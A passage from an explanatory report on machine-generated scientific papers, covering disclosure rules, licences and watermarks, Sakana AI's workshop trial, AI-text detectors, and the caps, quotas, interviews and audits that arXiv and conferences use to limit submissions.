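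Reforming careers would not stop someone who wants to build a weapon. For agents with access to biological, chemical or hacking tools, Jimenez and colleagues suggest testing before deployment, restricted capabilities and audit logs. Tomašev and colleagues suggest similar measures. The harder case is a general research agent that is harmless until a user connects it to such tools after its release.

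## What should authors disclose about machine-generated work?

Readers of a machine-generated paper often cannot tell that software wrote it. Withholding the software would do little to help, because people can switch to other tools, so developers and publishers have tried to make users disclose what the machine did. Most of their rules require authors to say whether they used AI, but few seem to require them to say how many attempts they discarded, which often matters more in deciding whether to believe the result.

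### Licences and labels

A developer can require disclosure in the licence for its code. It is unclear whether Sakana AI has done this, because published descriptions of its licences disagree. Lu and colleagues state that both versions of The AI Scientist are under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence. It requires people to keep certain notices when they pass on the code, but does not require them to label what the code produces. The software developer Hoang Yell, in *AI Scientist-v2*, says the later version has a custom "AI Scientist Source Code License" that legally obliges anyone who publishes the system's output to disclose AI authorship. The catalogue entry *Sakana AI Scientist (v1)* lists a non-standard licence for the first version, while *Sakana AI Scientist v2* (2026), in the same catalogue, describes the second version's licence as permissive.

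Some of these descriptions may be wrong, or Sakana AI may have changed the terms after some were written. Even if the terms changed, people who received a copy under the Apache licence can keep using that copy under the old terms. To know their duties, users need to read the licence file that came with their own download.

Even if the custom licence applies, Sakana AI would struggle to enforce it. The company would have to notice an undisclosed paper, show that it came from The AI Scientist rather than an ordinary coding agent, and find out who ran the software. The manuscript alone would rarely prove any of this. A journal that published the paper could retract it under its own rules, but could not sue over a licence it was not party to. Other licences that restrict users' behaviour share this problem. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) studies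 a generator that lets developers assemble such licences from ready-made clauses, and argues for new tools to track who adopts the clauses and whether users obey them.

A project might also lose its standing as open source if its licence includes a disclosure clause. In March 2025, members of the Open Source Initiative's licence-review mailing list discussed a proposed licence that would require people who share a model's output to say that it "may contain AI-generated content". They debated whether an open-source licence can place any requirements on output. Riehle (2025), in *Notice requirement for model output*, replied that researchers already have to declare AI use when they submit articles, though they need only state its purpose, not which AI they used. Readers would learn even less from the proposed notice, since it could go on nearly any recent paper.

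Sakana AI also labels its own AI-generated papers. *The AI Scientist-v2* says that such papers should be clearly labelled wherever they appear in public, and that the team has always done this with both versions of the system. But anyone who runs the public code can delete the instruction that adds the label, or remove the label from the finished manuscript.

A hidden watermark is harder to remove. The underlying model uses certain words slightly more often according to a secret pattern, and anyone who knows the pattern can test a text for it. However, this kind of watermark depends on the company that runs the model, so the developer of a scaffold cannot guarantee it. Users of an open-weight model can switch it off, and rewriting the text with a second model weakens it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), a paper on watermarks for AI oversight, cites research on how hard it is to build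 a watermark that is both robust and publicly detectable. A watermark would also cover only the prose, so it would not show whether a machine ran the experiments.

### How Sakana AI handled its own trial

In the ICLR workshop trial, Sakana AI and its partners took precautions that went well beyond labelling. They treated the reviewers as participants in an experiment and obtained approval from the University of British Columbia's ethics board. They also had the consent of ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers, and agreed with the organisers on three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers. Reviewers did not know which submissions were machine-generated, but they could decline to review any that might be.

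The advance agreement to withdraw the papers, whatever their scores, also kept them off the public review site. Sakana AI explained that researchers had not yet decided whether they wanted machine-generated papers in the same venues as human-written ones.

*The AI Scientist-v2* is inconsistent about what the reviewers knew and when. It says they heard in advance that some submissions might be AI-generated, but also that they learned of the experiment only after peer review. They may have received a general warning first and the details later, which would fit Lu and colleagues' published ethics statement.

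Reviewers could not have learned from the general warning how much selection went into each paper. The system first proposed about 20 ideas. The team then changed the prompt to encourage practical applications and got about 20 more. People picked three of these roughly 40 ideas, ran the whole system several times on each with different random seeds, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. The team compares this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out. The team describes the process openly in its technical report, but a reviewer with only the manuscript could not have known about it.

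The team also checked the code of the paper that scored well enough for acceptance and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. This leakage could seriously distort the paper's results. Two of the three reviewers let the team publish their reviews, and neither review mentions the overlap, even though both reviewers knew they might be reading a machine's work.

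This protocol is a good model for an experiment on peer review, but it would not suit everyday submissions. It needed an ethics board, cooperative organisers and a team willing to give up the publication. Someone who downloads the same code to get a paper published would not want to give it up.

### Who answers for the paper?

Most publishers want authors to disclose AI use in the acknowledgements, and to describe it in the methods section if AI helped with the research itself. Kennesaw State University's *AI Disclosure Requirements in Research and Publishing*, a comparison of policies, finds that no major journal or funding agency lets authors list an AI as a co-author, because only people can be accountable for the work. It credits Cambridge University Press with the first AI ethics policy from a major academic publisher, in March 2023.

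Disclosure rules vary. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the proceedings of many computer science conferences, allows AI tools in research but requires authors to disclose their use fully, according to *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026). *Bibliometric Analysis of Publisher and Journal Instructions to Authors on Generative-AI* (2023) quotes a narrower rule then in force at the engineering society IEEE. Authors had to disclose AI-generated text in the acknowledgements and cite the AI system in every section that contained such text. Another set of instructions in the same survey covered the use of AI in writing but not in data analysis.

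Disclosure rules that cover only AI-generated text made sense when people mostly used chatbots to write, but they fit automated research systems badly. Suppose a system chooses a question, runs the experiments and drafts a paper, and its user then rewrites every sentence by hand. Under such a rule, the user may have nothing to declare, while a scientist who did all the research and had a model smooth the English would have to make a statement.

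Agents4Science reversed the usual rule by requiring an AI as the main author, and had people estimate how much of the work AI had done at each stage. These estimates are subjective, but readers learn much more from them than from a sentence in the acknowledgements. Other venues could ask for the same breakdown and still list only human authors.

Some people think the ban on AI authors is a mistake. In the title of a 2025 article cited in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, Abernethy urges journals to let language models co-author articles. Listing the software would show more accurately who did the work. But an author also has to answer questions, correct errors and accept the consequences of fraud, and a program can do at most the first two.

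A human name on a paper is not much of a guarantee either. *AICID* (2026) cites a case study by a researcher who found an AI-generated article published under his name. Even a willing author may not have read the paper closely. A venue would learn more if the named person had to state what they had checked, for example that they had rerun the main experiment and opened every cited work. A false statement about specific checks would also be easier to punish than a vague acceptance of responsibility.

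*AICID* proposes giving each AI scientist a unique identifier so that databases can record its papers as AI-generated. It deliberately leaves open whether an AI should count as an author. Identifiers would help honest users and make machine-generated papers easier to count. But a released system is hard to identify because its users can change it. The AI Scientist, for example, behaves differently with each underlying model, and any user can rewrite its prompts. An identifier would therefore need to record the code version and the models as well as the system's name, and a dishonest user could still omit it.

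### What a fuller statement would contain

Ding and colleagues offer a more demanding standard. When they surveyed autonomous research systems, they recorded seven things about each one:

- the stages of research it covers
- how autonomous it is
- how its developers evaluated it
- what they released
- where people stepped in
- how anyone checked for novelty
- how the developers selected the results they reported

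They then turned their analysis into a checklist for reviewers, which links each disclosure to the fault it addresses and to the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept.

The table applies the seven headings to an imaginary paper. Its author downloaded a research system, gave it a topic and submitted one of the manuscripts it wrote. The paper reports that a new training method cuts an image classifier's error rate from 12.0% to 11.2%.

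| Heading | What the author discloses | Fault this could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Stages of research | The system did everything from the idea to the manuscript. | Work that no person has checked |
| Autonomy | The system chose each experiment and stopped when its budget ran out. | An exaggerated claim about what the system did alone |
| Evaluation | One public dataset. The comparison method had its default settings. | A weak comparison that makes the new method look good |
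| Released material | Code, seeds and logs for this run only | A result that nobody can reproduce |
| Human involvement | The author picked 3 of 40 ideas and 1 of 15 manuscripts, and edited no text. | A person's good judgement presented as the system's |
| Novelty check | The system ran 20 literature searches. No expert looked. | An old method under a new name |
| Selection of results | 15 complete runs, 14 of them discarded. The chosen run made 84 experimental attempts. Of these, 31 crashed, 53 finished and 6 are in the paper. | A lucky result |

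Several of these answers should worry a reviewer. The comparison method may have performed worse only because nobody tuned it, and an expert might immediately recognise the "new" method as an existing one. Someone who read only the manuscript would probably miss both problems.

The last row matters most for the headline result. Suppose that none of the ideas works, and that each complete run has a 5% chance of showing an improvement this large by luck. With 15 independent runs, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. The manuscript would look the same after one run or 15, so readers need to know how many runs were discarded.

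The author could repair much of the damage by testing the chosen method once more on fresh data, with the settings fixed in advance. A useless method would pass this test only about 5% of the time, however many runs came before it. A venue that asks for the number of attempts should also ask whether the author confirmed the result afterwards. Otherwise it would penalise people for exploring widely, which is a sensible way to use a cheap system.

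Authors fill in the checklist themselves, so a dishonest author could delete the records of 14 runs and claim there had been only one. Complete logs make lying more work and help auditors find faults not reported in the paper, but an author can still withhold the logs of an entire run. The checklist will work best for honest authors who have not thought about how much selection they have done. There are probably many of them, since the software makes most of the choices.

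### Why authors say so little

Current practice falls far short of the checklist. An analysis in the journal PNAS found that only about 0.1% of 75,172 papers, or roughly 75, disclosed AI use. Nee and colleagues cite a study of four large publishers in which 12% of 2023 papers contained AI-influenced text. If the share in the PNAS sample was at least that high, fewer than one in a hundred of the papers with such text disclosed it. The two studies looked at different papers, and some of the undisclosed use was probably minor editing that the journals' rules exempted, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain much of it.

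One likely reason is that authors fear disclosure will count against them. If disclosure lowered a paper's chance of acceptance by 5 percentage points, and a venue caught 1% of the authors who hid their use of AI, an author who cared only about publishing would stay silent unless the punishment were as bad as losing five accepted papers. These figures are invented, but real detection rates may well be this low, and few authors would expect so severe a punishment for leaving out a disclosure sentence.

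It is uncertain how much disclosure actually hurts a paper's reception. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes mixed evidence on how disclosures affect readers' trust in a paper and their view of its quality. In its own survey, people thought disclosure less necessary when a human was more involved in using the AI. If readers think that closely supervised use needs no statement, they may take any statement as a sign of loose supervision, which would give careful authors a good reason not to disclose.

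The same study examined disclosure statements in papers from ICLR 2026 and EMNLP 2025 (a large conference on language processing), which both had disclosure policies. Authors did not disclose what people expected them to. So even when a policy produces many statements, they can leave out the uses that readers care about.

Writing a good disclosure statement is also hard. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* criticises publishers for treating disclosure as simple reporting, when authors find it demanding and worry about how their use of AI will look. It is difficult to reconstruct months of conversations with a model, and harder to decide which ones mattered.

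Statements are often very short as a result. *FirstResearch* (2026), a paper about an AI research agent, discloses that the draft manuscript and the research packages it evaluates "were generated with AI assistance". It also warns that language models did the judging and that this should not replace expert review. The warning is useful and more candid than most, but "AI assistance" could mean anything from correcting grammar to doing the whole project, and the statement omits what the human authors checked.

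A standard form would help with disclosure. *AI Usage Cards* (2023) proposed one with headings that follow the steps of a scientific project, and with machine-readable formats that let researchers study AI use across many papers. An automated research system could fill in most of this form from its logs, including the number of failed runs. An automatically completed form would be a better default for developers to release than a one-line label. Users could still delete it, but honest users would no longer have to write it themselves.

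### Can detectors catch the rest?

A venue that uses a detector to find undisclosed AI text risks punishing people who wrote their own papers. NeurIPS faced this problem with its 2026 rule on position papers, when reports of desk rejections led to a dispute over false positives (human-written papers that a detector labels as AI-generated).

The dispute is hard to settle because scores from the detector Pangram depended heavily on passage length in the conference's own tests. If NeurIPS had rejected every position paper that scored 100%, it would have lost about 273 of the 969 submissions when Pangram scored the text in long passages and 21 when it scored short ones, though the authors' conduct was the same.

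The false positive rate is also uncertain. Pangram put none of the 159 papers from before ChatGPT over the 50% threshold, but with a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be nearly 2%. At that rate, a conference that received 969 entirely human-written papers and rejected everything above the threshold would wrongly reject about 18. Papers from 2022 are also an easy test, because their authors had not used ChatGPT to correct their English. Someone who writes in a second language and has a model polish each paragraph could easily get a high score.

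A rule about text is easier to defend for position papers than for most other research, because the argument and the writing are a large part of the contribution. In a paper about experiments, who or what did the research matters much more than the prose. It would be fairer to treat a high score as a reason to ask the author for drafts, logs or an explanation. Honest authors often have these, but a venue with thousands of high scores could not follow up on all of them.

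### Does the origin matter if the work is good?

Some researchers would rather judge a paper only by its quality. Sakana AI wants as much transparency as possible, but asks whether reviewers should assess the science on its merits before learning where it came from, to avoid bias. It also argues that what matters most is whether discoveries help people, not how machine science compares with human science.

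This view is convincing for a proof that Lean has checked, but less so for experiments, where the number of discarded attempts affects how far to trust the result. That is a reason to require all authors to report how many attempts they made, since people also select their best results. A machine makes the problem worse because it can finish 15 versions of a project in the time a person needs for one.

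Editors need to know whether a machine did the work so they can decide who should check what, and reviewers may want to decline machine-generated papers, as they could at the ICLR workshop. Without disclosure, nobody can measure how many such papers there are or whether they withstand scrutiny as well as others. These reasons seem strong enough to make disclosure mandatory, but they do not require reviewers to know a paper's origin from the start.

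A venue could have authors disclose machine-generated work to the editors when they submit, hide the disclosure from reviewers until they have given their first scores, and print it in the published paper. This would reduce the penalty that honest authors fear, although editors could be biased too. The main difficulty is that logs and code usually reveal that a machine produced them, so reviewers would have to score the manuscript before opening these records, and could then change their scores.

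## How can venues limit and review machine-generated papers?

Disclosure rules work only when authors are honest, so venues have also adopted measures for dishonest authors. In 2025 and 2026 they refused some kinds of paper, banned careless authors, limited how many papers each person can submit, and questioned authors about their own work. Most of these measures are less than a year old, and there is little evidence yet about their effects.

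### Refusing whole categories

arXiv started with papers that need no experiments. Since October 2025, authors of computer science review articles and position papers have had to show that the paper has already passed peer review, or moderators will probably reject it. 404 Media reported that arXiv was getting hundreds of review articles a month and considered many of them little more than annotated bibliographies. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of an old rule.

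The rule saves moderators time because they can look for proof of acceptance instead of judging the content. But journals and conferences have to review surveys that might otherwise have gone straight to arXiv, and honest authors' surveys may be out of date by the time a journal accepts them. The rule does not cover papers that report experiments, which are the kind The AI Scientist writes.

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, paused new submissions about AI for 90 days. It exempted papers that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted, and considered exceptions for empirical work on AI in society, such as a study of how AI affects workers. The pause let moderators reject the rest quickly while a committee drafted a policy on machine-generated work. But it applied to papers based on their topic rather than how they were written, so it blocked human-written essays on the future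 of AI and did not stop machine-generated papers on other subjects, such as housing.

### Banning authors for unchecked output

In May 2026, arXiv announced a penalty for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it. Dietterich, the computer scientist who had blamed a small group of prolific authors for much of the moderators' work, said arXiv would ban offenders for a year. After that, arXiv would post their papers only after a peer-reviewed venue had accepted them. He gave no end date for this requirement, so it could hurt offenders more than the ban.

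Moderators need "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked the output. Dietterich's examples, quoted by 404 Media, include invented references, a chatbot's leftover offer to revise a summary, and a note telling the author to replace a table's made-up data with real numbers. This standard protects people better than a text detector does, because anyone can confirm that a reference does not exist. However, it detects carelessness rather than automation. Someone running a research system can have the software check every reference and delete stray remarks. A scientist who let a chatbot tidy a bibliography could still be banned for a year.

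Two specialists in research integrity commented on arXiv's ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Anna Abalkina welcomed the ban because the field has many rules and few ways to enforce them. She thought it would mostly affect paper mills, and noted that authors could appeal. Reese Richardson doubted that arXiv could apply it widely. A study by Zhao and colleagues had found nearly 150,000 invented references on four preprint servers in 2025, and estimated that thousands of manuscripts containing them would appear on arXiv each year.

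If there were 3,000 such manuscripts a year and each took staff two hours, including appeals, arXiv would need about three full-time employees to handle them. It could punish only some offenders, but Richardson pointed out that authors have little reason to change if they will probably escape punishment even when caught. There appears to be no public count of the bans so far.

### arXiv's monthly cap

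The October 2026 cap is much easier to enforce. Each person can make two submissions per calendar month across all fields. A rejected paper counts toward the cap because moderators still had to read it, but a paper that the author withdraws before arXiv announces it does not. arXiv also kept its 2024 limit of three active submissions at a time, according to 闻乐 (2026), who adds that arXiv complained in its announcement about "salami papers", thin slices of what could have been one study. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

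arXiv counts only the person who submits the paper, not the co-authors. A laboratory with ten members can therefore post 20 papers a month by taking turns. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this, and arXiv itself advises co-authors to coordinate who submits. Avasthi (2026) points out that a paper mill can rotate submitters just as easily. The journal JPART, which publishes research on public administration, avoids this loophole by counting a manuscript against every listed author, but a student can then lose a place because of a paper that a supervisor chose to submit.

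Avasthi, who wants more scientists to use preprints, also objects to the principle. In her view, arXiv has let its volunteers' spare time limit how fast science enters the record, when it should have built software to share the work. She thinks the rule fails to stop the few people causing the trouble and restricts others, such as a student posting thesis chapters or a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work.

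Avasthi is right that the rule is blunt, though it probably does little harm to most honest authors. Two papers a month is 24 a year, far more than most people write, so the cap will usually delay their papers rather than keep them off arXiv. Better software would be preferable, but moderators had almost 9,000 support tickets in September and could not wait for it. Her more practical complaint is that arXiv has not said under what conditions it would lift the cap.

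Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in the cap's first month, 4.4% more than in September. One month can't show whether the cap worked, because we don't know how many papers would have arrived without it. Submissions had doubled in two years, growing by an average of about 3% a month. At that pace, October would have brought about 41,500, only slightly fewer than the actual total, and monthly totals often vary by more than that difference. Conference papers may also have raised the total, because authors often post them soon after submitting them and ICLR had just received an enormous number.

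The cap could also work as intended and barely change the total number of submissions. If 500 people would each have submitted five papers in October and the cap limited them to two, it would remove 1,500 papers. That is less than 4% of the month's submissions, and ordinary growth could easily hide the drop. Contaldi's data on mathematics suggest that most of the recent growth comes from people who submit only a few papers each.

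More months of data will help show the effect of arXiv's submission cap, but the cap began in every field on the same day, so no unaffected field is available for comparison. arXiv could instead compare people who used to submit three or more papers a month with those who submitted one or two, and publish the number of rejections and support tickets before and after the cap.

### Quotas at conferences and journals

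Machine learning conferences have set much higher limits per author, with a stricter limit for newcomers. ICLR allows each author 20 papers at its 2027 conference, but at most one of these can be a paper whose authors all lack the publications needed to serve as a reviewer. The computer vision conference CVPR has adopted the same newcomer rule for 2027 and keeps its existing limit of 25 papers per author.

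STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, has been stricter. Its *Explaining the New Policies* sets a limit of five for 2027. The conference usually gets about 800 submissions and expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more, if it did nothing.

ICLR's limit of 20 papers per author affects almost nobody. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. The organisers say they find it hard to imagine contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they worried that a lower limit might hurt junior researchers whose supervisors put their own names on every paper. The newcomer rule matters more, because about 40% of the 2026 submissions without a qualified reviewer had an author with more than one such paper.

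Even so, STOC's organisers report that ICLR 2027 received 60,000 submissions, three times as many as in 2026. Without the limits, there might have been even more. But a limit on each author cannot stop growth that comes from more people submitting one paper each.

The newcomer rule also gives people a reason to add a qualified reviewer who did no work on the paper. ICLR acknowledges this and asks people to report such offers. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026) proposes a quota that makes adding names less rewarding. Each author starts with a budget, say 2, and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

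0.1 + 0.9/H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*a*.

A single-author paper counts as 1 toward its author's limit of 2, so someone who always works alone can submit two. With ten authors, H is about 2.93 and the paper counts as about 0.41 for each author, so the same ten people can submit four papers together. If the rule divided each paper equally among its authors, it would count as 0.1 for each and the group could submit 20. Someone who listed nine idle colleagues as coauthors could therefore go from two papers to four under the proposed rule, or to 20 under equal division. No such formula stops the nine colleagues from each submitting two of the papers as their own.

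The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) has used a version of this rule since July 2026. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report, people who publish alone can submit two papers a year, and people whose papers all have nine authors can submit nine. Submissions had tripled in a year, and single-author submissions had risen thirteenfold.

Venues must also decide which papers to refuse when an author exceeds the submission limit. If two co-authors are each one paper over, refusing a paper they wrote together brings both within the limit, while refusing papers by submission number might eliminate two. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) applied a smarter selection method to 11 years of ICLR data and reduced unnecessary desk rejections by up to 19%. This particularly helps junior co-authors, who may have submitted only one paper.

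### Paying with reviews

ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) goes further than a quota by limiting reviewed papers to the number the venue's reviewers can handle. The venue handles submissions for several large conferences on language processing, and received about 17,000 in May 2026. Since October, each submission has had to name a qualified person who will review or chair for the venue. One person can support at most two submissions, which means up to ten reviews. Submissions without a supporter enter a lottery for any remaining capacity, and the organisers desk-reject those not drawn. Each author can submit at most 20 papers per round, with at most five as first author.

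This is the only measure here that keeps the reviewing load under control however many people submit, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage. In May, 38% of submissions came from authors with no available publication record, and most of these authors had submitted only one paper. The organisers considered giving newcomers one free submission but concluded that it was not feasible. Instead, they are widening the qualifications for reviewers and planning a mentoring programme.

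A supporter can be someone other than an author, so newcomers don't have to give anyone false credit. But they must know someone willing to vouch for the paper and do up to five reviews, which is easier at Stanford than at a small university without a research group in the field.

Forcing people to review does not make them careful. In 2026, ICLR tried a penalty, desk-rejecting any paper whose nominated reviewer behaved irresponsibly. *Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions?* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) studied how authors could choose nominees to reduce this risk. If ten papers share one nominee who has a 5% chance of being irresponsible, there is a 5% chance of losing all ten. With ten different nominees of the same reliability, the chance of losing at least one paper is about 40%, but losing all ten is almost impossible. The expected loss is half a paper either way,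 and much of it falls on co-authors who did nothing wrong.

TMLR instead rewards active reviewers and editors by doubling their submission quota. This costs nothing and appeals most to people who submit a lot. However, the extra papers they can submit also need reviews. The scheme also rewards activity rather than care. Rewarding careful reviewing is difficult because somebody has to judge the reviews, and the area chairs in the ICML study tended to favour longer ones.

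### Charging a fee

A cash fee would make mass submission expensive without requiring venues to identify machine-generated papers. Suppose an accepted paper is worth $1,000 to its author, and a weak machine-generated paper costs $15 to produce and has a 10% chance of acceptance. Submitting the weak paper is then worth $100 on average, so a fee above $85 would make it unprofitable. An honest author whose paper has a 30% chance would still gain from submitting, since that chance is worth $300.

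But the fee works only if reviewing is good. If a lenient automated reviewer accepted half of the weak papers, each would be worth an average of $500 to its author, and only a fee above $485 would deter submission. A fee that high would deter honest authors too. Even $85 is a lot for a student in a poor country, and a venue that waives the fee for such students has to check who qualifies. No one seems to have tested a fee aimed at machine-generated papers, so these objections are also untested.

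### Asking authors about their own papers

In August 2026, Nihar Shah, a TMLR editor and one of the auditors of The AI Scientist, picked ten submissions that the journal was about to desk-reject and invited their authors to discuss them. One withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one agreed to a meeting but did not turn up. The other seven answered questions about technical details and about basics, such as what problem the paper addressed and what its symbols meant.

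| Result of the meeting | Papers |
|---|---|
| Answered everything | 1 |
| Explained the general idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| Could not answer basic questions | 3 |

All three papers in the last row had a single author. Two of these authors later emailed written answers, which the detector Pangram scored as entirely AI-generated. In another meeting, an author explaining the analysis unintentionally described p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result looks statistically significant. Even the author who answered everything had made a major error in one of the main results, admitted it, and received permission to resubmit a corrected version.

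TMLR accurately reports that most of the authors in the trial could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. But the trial covered only papers that editors had already judged inadequate, so it does not show how common the problem is among all submissions. It also changed none of the ten decisions. To learn whether questioning authors reveals problems that editors miss, the journal would have to try it on papers that it was about to send to reviewers.

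Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, or about three hours a paper. The news report presents this as too slow for current submission numbers, but reviewing a paper takes 11.7 hours, assuming ICLR's average number of reviews per paper and three hours a review. A meeting would therefore save time overall if it removed more than about a quarter of the papers discussed. However, editors would have to do this work, and there are far fewer editors than reviewers.

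TMLR will automate the interviews for some submissions from January 2027, according to its *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). The journal will use a system that Shah helped design. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model reads the manuscript and each author's stated contribution, then writes an exam. The author must pick the correct version of a fact from the paper, explain an unstated reason for a choice, define a background concept, and name a condition under which the method would fail.

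In a test of the exam, 31 researchers each answered eight questions about their own paper and eight about an unfamiliar one. A randomly chosen exam on a researcher's own paper had a higher score than a randomly chosen exam on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time. Researchers did not score significantly higher on unfamiliar papers from their own field, so general expertise was apparently not enough to score well. The multiple-choice questions were nearly useless because participants could search the PDF for the answers.

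A 90% success rate at comparing pairs is too low to justify rejecting people automatically. According to the news report, the lowest error rate was about 20%, which could mean one in five real authors would fail. Some participants complained that the grading was too rigid, and others worried about people who type slowly or write in a second language. Payan and colleagues advise against treating a failed exam as proof of a violation.

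The study also did not test people who generate a paper and then study it before the exam, the group TMLR most wants to catch. One participant had an AI explain the unfamiliar paper in advance and scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper. That result is encouraging but comes from only one person. The sessions were also supervised, which made it hard to get help from a model during the exam. Getting such help could be much easier at home.

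STOC asks every author team for a video explaining the paper. This takes reviewers little time, because they need to watch it only if they suspect that the authors do not understand the work. But authors can read from a script, and nobody can ask them a follow-up question. STOC also publishes submissions with the authors' names to hold them accountable for what they submit. Reviewers can then judge papers by their authors' reputations, as Kuhle fears. The conference lets reviewers use language models to support their judgement. Kim and colleagues found that such help had almost no effect on scores when it was limited.

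### Rejecting more papers early

Desk rejection saves more reviewing time than any other measure already in wide use. TMLR desk-rejected about 6% of submissions in 2023 and now desk-rejects about 53%. But an editor who spends only a few minutes on each paper may reject good work. Reiter (2026), in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, says that people should check every suspected case of AI writing and that rejecting a paper based only on a detector's output is bad practice.

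Venues are also starting to automate this step. The human-computer interaction conference CHI has introduced "Assisted Desk Rejects" for 2027, and Echtler (2026) has asked the organisers to publish the language model and instructions used for them. Publishing the instructions would let authors check whether the process is fair, but would help people write papers that pass. A venue could reduce this conflict by publishing its error rates on a set of old papers and keeping the exact wording of the instructions private.

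TMLR will also raise its standard in January. The journal already expects more than a typical class project, and its editors will start treating research as class-project work if someone could do it by giving an agentic system a few generic prompts. Editors won't have to argue about who wrote a paper, because the standard applies equally to a person who spent months on something a machine can do in a day. They can also run a released research system on the paper's topic to see what it produces.

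A drawback is that small but correct results may no longer qualify. TMLR's examples of more ambitious work include laboratory experiments and large training runs, which many university groups cannot afford. Its other suggestions, such as making a tool the public can use, are cheaper. TMLR will also ask each author to explain in a sentence or two how the paper fits their long-term research, but a language model can write that explanation as easily as it can write the paper.

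### Random audits

A venue could ask a random sample of authors for their workflow records and have an expert go through them. No large conference seems to have tried this. Auditing 5% of ICLR's 2026 submissions at ten hours each would have taken about 9,800 hours. If each review took three hours, that is roughly 4% of the time ICLR's reviewers spent.

Avasthi favours a broader version, in which papers with good records of their data, code and use of AI get through moderation faster. She argues that honest researchers produce these records anyway, while faking them for many empty papers would be hard. Payan and colleagues are more cautious, and note that such records take time for authors to maintain and for evaluators to inspect. An automated research system writes its logs automatically, so the burden may fall more heavily on people who work by hand. Venues that adopt such a rule would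 have to accept an ordinary notebook as well as a complete machine log.

Audits also can't find runs that an author has hidden completely, but they are a good way to expose selective reporting, because the records can list attempts the author left out of the paper. Quotas wouldn't expose selective reporting, and an interview would reveal it only if the author described it, as one did to Shah.

### Separate venues

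Agents4Science was a separate venue for machine-generated papers. Automated reviewers rated the submissions first, and human experts read only those that scored well. This order suits a lenient automated reviewer, like the one Lu and colleagues tested, because it rejects few good papers and the experts can catch the weak ones it lets through. It is unknown whether the conference's automated reviewers were similarly lenient.

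A separate venue for machine-generated papers is useful for studying automated research systems and gives honest users a place to submit their work. It will do little to reduce the load on other venues, because someone who wants a prestigious publication has no reason to choose a conference that labels the paper as machine-generated. The main conferences would have to refuse machine-generated papers to divert them to the separate venue, but reviewers often cannot recognise them.

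Hiemstra (2026) would instead have conferences invite their speakers and let everyone else post papers online. He thinks this could improve the representation of women and researchers from poorer countries. This system would remove the reviewing burden, but organisers might invite people they already know. An unknown researcher with an excellent result would also lose one of the few ways to get noticed.

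### One operator with 100 papers

One person with no publication record could use a released system to produce 100 machine learning papers for $1,500. At a conference without limits, reviewing them would take about 1,170 hours. The table shows what this person could do under each measure, using the fee and audit rate from the examples above.

| Measure | What the operator can do under one name | Easiest way around it |
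|---|---|---|
| arXiv's rule on surveys and position papers | Submit all 100, because they report experiments | None needed |
| arXiv's one-year ban | Submit until moderators find clear proof of unchecked output | Have software check the references and remove stray remarks |
| arXiv's monthly cap | Submit 2 a month, so that all 100 take over four years | Recruit 50 submitters |
| ICLR's limits | Submit 1 | Add a qualified reviewer as co-author, and submit up to 20 |
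| ACL Rolling Review's policy | Enter 5 in the lottery | Find people to vouch for the papers |
| TMLR's quota | Submit 2 a year | Submit under other people's names |
| Interviews | Submit only what the operator can explain | Study the papers, or recruit someone who understands them |
| A fee of $85 | Submit all 100 for $8,500 | Submit only the most promising |
| Audits of 5%, with a ban for false records | Expect five audits, with a 0.6% chance of none | Fake the logs, or use many names |
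| A separate venue | Submit all 100, mostly for automated reviewers to read | Submit elsewhere |

Limits per person work best against this operator. ICLR's newcomer rule alone would cut the reviewing time from 1,170 hours to about 12. Audits also put far more pressure on a mass submitter than on an ordinary author, who has only a 5% chance of facing one. Both measures depend on the venue knowing authors' real identities. SocArXiv requires an ORCID, a permanent identifier for researchers, and ACL Rolling Review now requires one for every co-author. But anyone can register for an ORCID, so requiring one makes false identities inconvenient but doesn't prevent them.

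If 100 people each download the system and submit one paper, the reviewing time is again 1,170 hours. But ICLR's limits and arXiv's cap wouldn't block any of these papers, and each person would have a 95% chance of escaping an audit. This case is probably closer to the real problem, because the recent growth involves so many authors. ACL Rolling Review's policy would still protect its reviewers, but its lottery would be as likely to discard a newcomer's excellent paper as a worthless one. A short interview before the lottery could remove some authors who don't understand their own papers and give the other newcomers a better chance of a review.
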